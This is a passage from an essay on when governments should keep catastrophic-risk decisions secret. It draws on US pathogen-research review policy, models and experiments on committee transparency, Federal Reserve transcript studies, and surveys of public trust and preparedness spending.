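Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a government can release withheld information later but can't make published information secret again.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, adds a reason for leaving such decisions to a group. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will publish. However, the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten officials can block a release, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking harmless information for dangerous, then harmless information has about a 40% chance of being blocked.

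Bostrom has also explored a much more drastic kind of delegation. As Sundaram (2023) describes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Bostrom compares new technologies to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been beneficial, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. If the urn contains one, Bostrom sees few ways to avoid drawing it without much more surveillance and a world authority capable of decisive action, though he concedes that this might not be desirable overall. Sundaram objects that people tend to overlook the options between strict central control and leaving scientists alone, such as training, professional norms and laboratory culture.

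Secrecy also keeps information from people who could reduce the danger. Software engineers sensibly compromise by keeping security flaws secret for a limited time. When Google's Project Zero finds a flaw, it normally tells the software's maker privately and allows 90 days for a repair before publishing the details. The deadline matters because a company has less reason to fix flaws that stay secret.

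The risk of misuse mainly justifies keeping details secret. An attacker gains little from knowing how a government weighs deaths against economic damage, or how far ahead it plans. Misuse is also a weak reason for secrecy about floods and volcanoes, and a House of Lords committee has made a similar distinction between malicious and non-malicious risks.

### Gaming the threshold

Anyone who knows a threshold can try to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers deposited slightly less each time, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up deposits to avoid the report. The US tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to help choose which returns to audit. The stakes are higher with catastrophic risks. A hostile state that knew exactly which provocation would bring a military response could do everything short of it. A governor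 who knew that 100 cases of a disease would close the schools might stop testing before the count reached 100.

Boyd and Wilson list security weaknesses, harm to international relations and "perverse investments" among the reasons people give for redacting a risk register, but they still want openness to be the default.

The argument for secret thresholds depends on having an opponent who can respond to them, so it doesn't apply to asteroids. Secrecy also lets officials cheat, because they can move a threshold unnoticed when a measurement is inconvenient. Kent saw this problem in the collider case, where nobody had said beforehand how small the risk had to be.

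Random checks are a good way to keep a rule public without making it easy to evade. If inspectors announce that they will examine a quarter of all reports, but not which ones, someone who files four false reports has about a two in three chance of having at least one of them examined.

### Candour

Advisers are less likely to suggest that a minister's favourite programme is useless, or admit that they don't understand a forecast, if they expect to be quoted in the press. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), observing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It nevertheless ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, because a criminal court needed them.

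The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison reportedly said later that they would never have agreed on a constitution if they had debated in public. His notes of the debates were published in 1840, after every delegate had died.

This argument is plausible, and researchers have tested it using experiments and the records of real committees. But it mainly supports keeping minutes private, because a committee can argue in private and then publish its criteria, its evidence and the reasons for its decision without saying who changed their mind. Privacy also spares advisers embarrassment when they say nothing useful and simply agree with the chair.

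### Expertise

Stephen Breyer argues that public pressure helps to cause poor prioritisation. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), published the year before he joined the Supreme Court, he describes a case he had heard as a federal appeals judge about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, the parties went to court over whether to spend another $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year. The extra spending would raise that to 245 days, although no children were eating soil there because the site was a swamp.

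Breyer argues that agencies spend enormous sums on small risks and neglect larger ones because of a vicious circle. The public becomes alarmed about a hazard, Congress responds with strict laws, and regulators who lack good evidence make cautious assumptions that produce alarming risk estimates, which add to the public's alarm. He proposes a small, prestigious group of career civil servants with experience in several agencies. The group would compare risks across the whole government and have enough protection from politicians to move effort to where it would save more lives.

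Some of what Breyer treats as error may be a difference in values. The psychologist Paul Slovic found, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), that ordinary people consider expected deaths but also dread, whether those at risk had a choice, and whether many people could die at once. An official who counts only expected deaths might reasonably want to hear from the public, particularly about catastrophes.

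Specialists also overlook some risks. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of a new technique for combining genetic material. They had voluntarily paused some experiments beforehand, and their recommendations became the basis for much of the later regulation, which makes Asilomar one of the best examples of experts governing themselves. But Sundaram reports that about 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare, which may have been the technology's most catastrophic use.

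The opposite worry is that openness gives too much influence to people with time and money. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) points out that businesses use disclosure rules to learn about rivals, and that the losers of a legislative battle use them to fight it again. This is a good reason to protect Breyer's group from lobbying and dismissal, but not to keep its criteria secret. Central banks publish their forecasts and reasons, and in many countries ministers can't sack the governor for raising interest rates. Boyd and Wilson similarly want a body for extreme risks that is both transparent and separate from daily politics.

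### Secret decisions and secret rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), offers a way to accept some secrecy without giving officials unlimited discretion, by distinguishing between keeping a decision secret and keeping secret the rule that allows it. The underlying conflict, in words that Rahul Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see, but some policies that citizens want would fail if they were public. The residents of a town might vote for unmarked police cars, for example, but publishing a list of the cars would defeat the purpose.

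Thompson answers that a government may keep a decision secret if citizens know the rule for doing so and can argue about it. If the rule is also secret, they don't know there is anything to ask about.

One way for governments to apply his distinction is to publish the criteria and protect the details, as with the scoring of biological attacks. Readers could then check the criteria but not the figures used to apply them.

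Another option is to release the full record after a fixed delay. This protects candour and prevents bank runs, but the release may come too late to change the decision, and some information will still be dangerous in twenty years.

A government can also give security clearance to outsiders, let them read everything, and have them report publicly on whether officials followed the published criteria. Unlike ordinary readers, they can check the figures. As with red teams, it matters a lot who chooses them, and it would be safer to let the opposition in parliament choose some. These arrangements work better together, since cleared reviewers have something definite to check only if the criteria are written down.

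### The review of risky pathogen research

Some scientists alter viruses and other microbes in ways that could make them more dangerous to people, often to learn how a pandemic might start. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, finds that this work has advanced knowledge of how diseases infect people and spread. It finds no broad agreement on how much the work has contributed directly to vaccines or treatments, but broad agreement that an accidental or deliberate release could be very harmful. This field has real information hazards, so it is a fair test of Thompson's distinction.

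In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, affecting 21 projects. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a special review for proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Its eight published criteria required, among other things, that the potential benefits justify the risks, that no safer method be equally effective at answering the question, that the laboratory be able to do the work safely, and that the research be ethically justifiable.

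The criteria were reasonable, but the reviewers saw a proposal only if the funding agency referred it. The agency was supposed to refer research it "reasonably anticipated" would involve such a pathogen. In January 2023 GAO complained that HHS had never defined the phrase. One expert thought it could mean "more likely than not", while others might take it to mean "certain". HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, but officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which referred the proposals, considered the criteria adequate. The reviewers' advice was also not binding.

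HHS kept most of the reviewers' names confidential. It gave House Republicans some of the names in confidence, citing the reviewers' personal security, according to a letter quoted in The Federalist's *Secretive Committee On Risky Virus Research Should Be More Open, Chair Says* (2022). The letter called on HHS to publish who took part and how they had weighed the risks and benefits. Chris Hassell, the committee's chair and only publicly known member, acknowledged the need for more transparency. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which advises the government, thought the confidential process protected sensitive information and helped the reviewers talk openly, but that public trust required more transparency.

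Threats against scientists are a serious reason to withhold names. Still, since June 2025 NIH has published the names of biosafety committee members at the institutions it funds, and has expected those institutions to post the committees' minutes. HHS could also have described the national reviewers' expertise without naming them.

The secrecy about decisions is harder to defend. The HHS group reviewed only four projects before the system ended, and two official accounts of one of them conflict. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found a project referred in 2019 acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. But ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the group, states in *Research Reviews* that the reviewers found the risky part of the project unacceptable as proposed. ASPR doesn't publish proposals for work that NIH declined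 to fund, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right or how strictly the group applied its own criteria.

They also cannot tell why there were so few referrals. NIH staff may have missed some projects. Researchers may also have removed the risky part to avoid the review, as NIH procedures allowed, in which case the system was working better than it appears from the number of referrals. Figures on how many proposals researchers changed at that stage would help settle the question without revealing anything dangerous.

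In 2026 GAO found that HHS shared more information about its risk reviews with other parts of the government than with the public. Officials at two HHS agencies supported publishing general information, such as how many proposals they had rejected because of the risk. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to. This clearly fails Thompson's standard, because no public rule explained why the information should be secret. As of December 2025, HHS had still not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations to clarify the rules for referral and say more about the reviewers.

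### The changes of 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that was due to take effect a year later. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it deserved an A minus. He liked its clarity but was disappointed that the government would not give the public details of the research it evaluated.

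On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, and NIH then suspended funding for the projects it considered dangerous. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that would produce, or would carry a substantial risk of producing, any of seven kinds of dangerous result, if that result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such a result must go to a new, independent review body.

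| | 2017 system | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sending a proposal to review | "Reasonably anticipated", with no definition | Experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood" |
| Criteria for the reviewers | Eight, all public | The new body writes its own |
| Reviewers' names | Mostly confidential | The body must provide them |
| Decisions | Short summaries, without the rejected proposals | A public report every year, with some details withheld |

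The policy is more open than the old system in important ways. It names the grounds for withholding information from the annual report, including national security, laboratory security and commercial confidentiality. This is the kind of public rule for secrecy that Thompson asks for, although the government will still decide what falls under it. Review should normally take up to 90 days, but the heads of agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days in a declared health emergency or for national security. This is similar to Scarry's approach, because officials have chosen the procedure before an emergency happens. The body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work needs no review, which makes it riskier for researchers to exploit the definition to avoid review.

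However, the policy doesn't specify who will receive the reviewers' names or require the body to publish its criteria. "Non-trivial likelihood" is also nearly as vague as the phrase that GAO criticised. Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

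Vague criteria can lead to poor prioritisation. The Chinese news site Huxiu covered the dispute over new US rules on high-risk pathogen research in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). It reported that about half of the 40 projects that remained paused involved tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd disease to single out if the aim is to prevent a sudden pandemic. Pausing such work could lead to deaths without much reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

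The policy required agencies to set up the review body by October 18, 2026, and to issue guidance to research institutions by November 17. ASPR has promised to post the body's reviews but has not yet listed any. In mid-November, the flagged projects were still on hold, and *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for guidance.

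## Studies of committees that work in public and in private

If the argument about candour is right, advisers who expect an audience will hold back some of what they think. Economists and psychologists have looked for this effect using mathematical models, laboratory experiments and the transcripts of a real committee. Their results suggest that an audience makes people more conformist but can also make them better prepared. These effects depend largely on what the audience sees and whether it ever learns who was right.

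### Prat's model

The economist Andrea Prat shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that it is useful for the public to see how an adviser's recommendations turned out, but that seeing the recommendations themselves can make the advice worse.

The adviser in his model wants to seem competent, but neither she nor the public knows whether she is. She sees some private evidence and picks one of two answers. The public then revises its opinion of her.

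Prat gives an abstract numerical example, which we can restate as a question about whether a danger is growing or shrinking, with each equally likely. Half of all advisers are able and half are poor. An able adviser always recognises a growing danger, but when the danger is shrinking, her evidence is no better than a coin toss. A poor adviser's evidence is no better than a coin toss in either case.

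Suppose the public learns only whether the advice was right. Right advice raises its confidence that the adviser is able from 50% to 60%, and wrong advice lowers it to 40%. She therefore follows her evidence and is right 62.5% of the time.

Now suppose the public also learns what she said. If it expects advisers to follow their evidence, it will judge them like this:

| Her answer | Public's confidence in her if the danger was growing | If it was shrinking |
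|---|---|---|
| "Growing" | 67% | 50% |
| "Shrinking" | 0% | 50% |

Saying "growing" never hurts the adviser and sometimes helps her a lot, so she says it whatever her evidence shows. Every other adviser does the same. Their advice is now right only half the time, and the public can't tell which advisers are able.

Publishing recommendations isn't always harmful in the model. If able advisers could also recognise a shrinking danger at least 75% of the time, neither answer would make an adviser look much more able than the other. Advisers would then follow their evidence, and publication would help the public identify the good ones. Prat notes that recommendations reveal the most about advisers in the same cases where a promise to publish them is most likely to make the advice worse.

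Prat also considers what happens when the public may never see the results, and concludes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". An adviser who gives the flattering answer against her own evidence risks embarrassment only if somebody finds out she was wrong. He therefore recommends that governments avoid revealing a decision before its consequences are visible. This is a problem for work on catastrophic risks, where the consequences may not be visible for a century.

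### A warning about an outbreak

Take an invented health ministry whose adviser assesses 100 disease outbreaks, of which 20 are serious. Her evidence is right 70% of the time.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Reassuring evidence | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The chance that an outbreak is serious is 14 in 38, or about 37%, after alarming evidence and just under 10% after reassuring evidence. If missing a serious outbreak does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, warning people is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%. The adviser should therefore warn after alarming evidence and stay quiet after reassuring evidence.

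If she does this, she will judge 70 out of 100 outbreaks correctly. An adviser who never warns anyone will judge 80 correctly, but he will miss all 20 serious outbreaks, while she will miss six. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does nine, her mistakes will do 78 units of harm and his will do 180. Ranking the two advisers by how often they are right therefore favors the one whose mistakes do more harm.

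The warning can damage her reputation even before anyone knows whether the outbreak is serious. Suppose half of all advisers are able and right 90% of the time, while the rest guess. Because most outbreaks aren't serious, an able adviser will see alarming evidence in 26% of them, compared with 50% for a guesser. If advisers report honestly, someone who gives a warning has a 34% chance of being able, compared with 60% for someone who stays quiet. A rational listener will therefore think less of an adviser for raising the alarm, even though she was right to raise it.

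Hiding her recommendation and publishing only whether she was right would not fix this, because even after alarming evidence, silence has a 63% chance of turning out to be correct. This makes the example harsher than Prat's model, in which the adviser's evidence always points to the answer more likely to be true.

A better remedy is to publish the decision criteria. The ministry could announce that it warns people whenever the chance is above 10%, and that it expects about 24 of every 38 warnings to be false alarms. The adviser could then report "37%" and leave the ministry to apply its rule. She would still have some reason to understate the risk, but a false alarm would no longer look like incompetence.

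### An experiment with coloured jars

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested similar ideas on 132 students in Zurich. The students played 20 rounds in groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. The voters had to work out the colour of a hidden jar, which was equally likely to be blue or red. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held 11 red balls and 9 blue ones.

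Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball certain to match the jar's colour. The others drew a ball at random, which matched only 55% of the time. The two voters could tell each other their colours, chat for 90 seconds and then vote. The group chose red only if both voted red, and otherwise chose blue. Finally, the observer learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. Voters earned more money the higher this estimate was, but nothing for choosing the right colour.

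| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Each person's vote as well | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The votes and the whole discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the observer see everything nearly doubled the errors with red jars and nearly halved them with blue jars. Both differences were statistically significant. Total errors rose by about six percentage points, but this increase is much less certain because each of the two totals has a standard error of more than three points.

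Groups in which one voter knew the answer and the other had a misleading ball never made a mistake in secret. When the observer could see everything and the jar was red, they were wrong 45% of the time. One reason is that the students lied about how much they knew. About half of those who claimed in the chat to be well informed were not, whereas in secret almost nobody lied. Another reason is that students didn't want to be seen changing their minds. Observers gave about 21 fewer points out of 100 to voters who announced the wrong colour but then voted correctly than to voters who had been right all along.

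Publishing only the votes was almost as harmful as publishing everything, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that it would be harmless because the voters could still confer in private. About 19% of the well-informed voters misled their partners about their colour, perhaps to look better by comparison. A committee that keeps its discussion private but publishes who voted for what may therefore lose much of the benefit of privacy.

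The pattern of errors came from the voting rule. Voters who refuse to change their minds rarely agree, so the group ends up with the default, which was blue. If red stood for a serious outbreak, and missing one were nine times as bad as a false alarm, full publicity would raise the average harm from mistakes by about 80%, assuming students behaved the same way. But if the default were to issue a warning unless both voters objected, publicity would reduce the harm by about 30%. A committee that debates in public should therefore be careful about which decision requires agreement.

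Unlike real advisers, the students had no reason to care about the right answer and no way to learn more before voting, so the experiment could detect harm from publicity but not any benefit from better preparation.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Psychologists have looked for that benefit by telling people they will have to justify their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the effect depends heavily on the audience and the timing. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed listeners who care about accuracy and whose own views are unknown. If people know what the listeners think, they tend to agree with them. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they tend to look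 for arguments that they were right.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between accountability for the process, where people must explain how they reached a decision, and accountability for the outcome, where they must answer for how it turned out. In the studies they reviewed, people who had to explain the process generally judged more carefully, while those who had to answer for the outcome were more inclined to keep investing in something that was failing. The review describes the studies without combining them into an overall effect size, and much of the research took place in laboratories, where people made a few judgements in a single session.

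Accountability for outcomes did better in a later and much longer experiment. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. People who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their process, and their lead grew over time. But accountability for process made people better at sharing what they knew.

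Those forecasters found out within months whether they were right, whereas reviewers of work on rare disasters can usually judge only the process. Asking about the process may also avoid Prat's problem. His adviser gives an answer without explanation, so the public can only compare it with its expectations. If she also had to publish her evidence and reasoning, a competent reader could distinguish a well-founded alarm from a guess.

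### The forgotten transcripts of the Federal Reserve

The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. When full, it has 19 members, seven of them governors based in Washington and 12 of them presidents of regional banks. It meets eight times a year. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes.

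Congressman Henry Gonzalez was putting pressure on the Federal Reserve in October 1993 when most members of its Open Market Committee learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts of their meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers now have nearly complete records from years when members thought nobody would read their words, as well as from years when they knew the transcripts would be published.

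Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used these records in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Members often argue against the chair's proposal and then vote for it, so Meade and Stasavage looked at the disagreements members voiced in discussion rather than at formal votes. Across 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, they found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after the change. In a summary for VoxEU, they wrote that the meetings used to be full of interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks, but that members had since come to rely more on prepared statements.

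Publication may not have caused this, since the economy also changed during those years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have to establish a reputation, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a recession affects the discussion for everyone.

Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, covering roughly four years before and four years after. They counted members' words, questions and use of figures, and used software to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics. They also divided each meeting into two parts: the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, and the discussion of policy, in which they have to respond to the chair's proposal.

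| | Change for all members after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Figures cited when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Figures cited when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made when discussing policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked when discussing policy | −29% | −52% |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. All percentages are relative to the average before the change.

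Judging by these figures, members probably prepared more and argued less. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, but a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity had a good effect, which they call discipline, and a bad one, which they call conformity.

The evidence about preparation is weaker than it looks. A nervous newcomer might cite more figures without understanding them, by reading out a table her staff had prepared. Hansen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a made-up date, October 1990, to check that they would find nothing. They found almost no statistically significant effects, but the estimated increase in newcomers' use of figures when discussing the economy was about as large as with the real date. That increase wasn't significant and may have been noise, but it makes the finding less secure.

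The direct evidence on dissent is also modest. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate that member's chance of dissenting. By this measure, publication made newcomers about three percentage points more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan. When they instead used the disagreements Meade had coded by reading the transcripts, the difference was no longer significant. The fall in questions is much larger and may matter more, because a committee can lose useful information when nobody asks about it.

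To compare the good effect with the bad one, Hansen and colleagues measured influence in roughly the way a search engine ranks web pages. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, went on to discuss the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, which suggests they were bringing something useful to the meetings. This is reasonable evidence that publicity did not silence them. It doesn't show that they were right, since a committee can also take up a mistaken idea because it is fashionable.

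The real argument might have moved from the recorded meetings to private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors one at a time before meetings to explain what he was inclined to do, and no transcript covers those visits. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan in private, so a shift to private discussion probably doesn't explain their results. Any committee that has to publish its debates still runs this risk, because outsiders may end up checking the record of a discussion held after the members had made up their minds.

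### Whether the recommendations improved

Dissent and preparation matter mainly because they may lead to better decisions. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) try to measure the quality of the recommendations themselves. They use 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, a much larger sample than in the earlier studies.

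Disagreement did fall after the change. Governors had disagreed with the chair about 29% of the time, and publication reduced this by about 10 percentage points. It reduced disagreement among the regional presidents by less than half as much. On the older reading, this decline would be a sign that the committee was losing information.

Iaryczower and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to publication. They count a recommendation as correct if it favours higher interest rates in a boom or lower ones in a recession. Publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions and less likely in booms. When they weight these effects by how likely a recession or a boom was at the time, the committee does better with publication throughout the period.

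Their explanation is that members have biases as well as information, with some habitually wanting high rates and others low ones. A member who wants to seem an impartial expert has to restrain her bias when her recommendations are public. Less dissent could therefore mean that members are withholding useful doubts, or that they are restraining their biases. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the second effect was larger.

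That conclusion relies on a complicated statistical model. Nobody can check directly which recommendations were correct, so Iaryczower and colleagues infer it from how members' recommendations varied together and with economic conditions. They also assume that some members are experts who always know the right answer, and they ignore any effect of publicity on how hard members work. The model correctly predicts about 70% of individual recommendations.

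They also found that publicity made the regional presidents pay more attention to their own regions, although the committee is supposed to set interest rates for the whole country. After the change, the typical president recommended an interest rate 0.14 points above the committee's choice when unemployment in the president's region was about three points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below the committee's choice when it was about three points above. On a national disaster committee, a member from a river valley might similarly feel she had to argue for flood walls once her neighbours could read the transcript.

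### From interest rates to rare disasters

Interest-rate decisions are close to ideal for publicity. Within a few years, people can get a fair idea from inflation and unemployment data of whether a decision was sensible. By the time the transcripts come out, readers can usually compare what each member said with what happened. Prat recommends roughly this order of events.

A committee on rare disasters can't rely on this. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 95% chance that it won't have happened by the time the transcripts appear five years later. A member who argued for expensive precautions will then probably look like an alarmist, however good her reasons were, while those who went along with everyone else will look sensible. The pressure to conform could therefore be considerably stronger than at the Federal Reserve. A longer delay would help only with disasters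 likely to happen before the transcripts appear.

The benefits could be smaller too. Thousands of economists and traders study what the Federal Reserve does, so a member who has prepared badly has reason to worry. Far fewer people could spot a weak argument about volcanic winters. But a disaster committee that meets twice a year with hardly any staff may have more room for improvement than one of the best-resourced committees in the world. The studies of interest rates can't show which matters more.

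These studies give some guidance about what to publish. In Prat's model and in the jar experiment, the harm comes from outsiders judging individuals by their recommendations. This fits the compromise of debating in private but publishing the criteria, evidence and reasons. A committee could also publish the range of its members' estimates without names, much as the scientists who advised the British government on Covid-19 published minutes that mostly did not attribute views to individuals. Members would then be less disciplined by concern for their personal reputations, though the committee as a whole would still have to defend its reasoning.

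Publishing the range of members' estimates is better than publishing only an agreed figure. Suppose nine members of a committee put the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 20%. The average is 2.9%, but a committee that wants to appear united may report 1%. If the committee publishes the tenth member's estimate, even anonymously, outsiders can ask what evidence it was based on.

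## How the public responds to candour and to spending on preparedness

Governments have a reason to keep their priorities private if officials lose the public's trust by admitting how little they know, or if ministers who spend on preventing disasters lose votes to rivals who promise something more visible. Surveys and experiments suggest that candour usually does little to reduce trust. The evidence on votes is less encouraging, at least in the United States.

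### What people say they want

Most New Zealanders want their government to plan for catastrophic risks. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,012 adults. Of these, 66% supported specific plans for extreme risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support rose with age, education, income and trust in scientists, but did not differ greatly between left and right.

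The survey did not measure what people would give up for a plan, though, and most people would not have to give up anything for one. Someone who wants a plan for nuclear war may also want plans for earthquakes, hospital waiting lists and road repairs, so asking about one worthy aim at a time can't show people's priorities.

In one experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should become the very highest priority of governments and society. In a 2024 preprint of this research, Matthew Coleman and colleagues report that the typical American put the chance of extinction at 5% but thought it would have to be about 30% to warrant that priority.

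A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than for almost any rival priority. Either people don't rank risks by expected deaths or they don't take their own percentages literally. Both are probably true to some extent. A government that published expected deaths as its criterion would therefore have to defend that criterion to people who don't use it, although discussion might change their minds.

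### What people would give up

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave preparedness $48 million. They treat this as a sign of weak support, because it is less than half and preparedness is usually better value. But they also report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, a ratio that would give preparedness about $3 million of the $100 million.

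Some participants first read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount they allocated to preparedness from $44.4 million to $49.7 million. The effect is clear but small for a message that described preventing 93% of the damage.

Participants also considered a dam that would save about $20 million each time the local river flooded, which happened once every ten years. Bechtel and Mannino randomly varied its price. Even at $14 million, the dam would pay for itself in about seven years on average. Support averaged 63 out of 100 at that price and 68 at $2 million. Participants apparently paid little attention to value for money when judging the dam. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voters will spot poor prioritisation, which often requires noticing which of two sensible projects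 is better value.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found more enthusiasm for prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and reminded them that extra spending might require higher taxes. When people had to choose, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. Even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government, a strong majority chose prevention. These opinions seem to have existed before the survey, because 30% of participants brought up prevention in their own words before anyone had mentioned it.

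The timing of the first survey probably raised support for prevention a little. When Gilens and colleagues repeated some of the questions with 2,104 people in autumn 2023, most still preferred prevention, but support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.0 points for relief. It is also easier to agree that taxes might rise than to pay them, and both surveys used online panels rather than random samples.

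### Admitting uncertainty

Honest risk estimates are usually vague, and officials may fear that admitting this will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read instead that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

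| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the writers, while the vague warning reduced both. In a second experiment, the vague warning again reduced trust in the number, but not in the writers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later tested ranges for Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers but had no effect on trust in their source.

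This result is close to ideal, because readers should trust a number slightly less when they learn it is uncertain, but have no reason to think worse of the person who told them. A committee that publishes "between 1% and 20%" should therefore do better than one that publishes "about 3%, though this is uncertain".

People disagree about ranges in ways the averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25% to 49% of participants in various studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. An official who publishes a range should therefore expect some criticism.

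Findings about unemployment figures may also not apply to nuclear war. The range for unemployment went only about 5% above and below the estimate, whereas experts' estimates of a catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of ten or more. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of the range made little difference, but a tenfold range could still look like an admission of ignorance. Their experiments also dealt with facts about the past and present. Other research has found that people dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future, as they must when preparing for a disaster.

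### Disclosing bad news

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the drawbacks of vaccines they wanted people to take. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, compared vague, reassuring messages with messages that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

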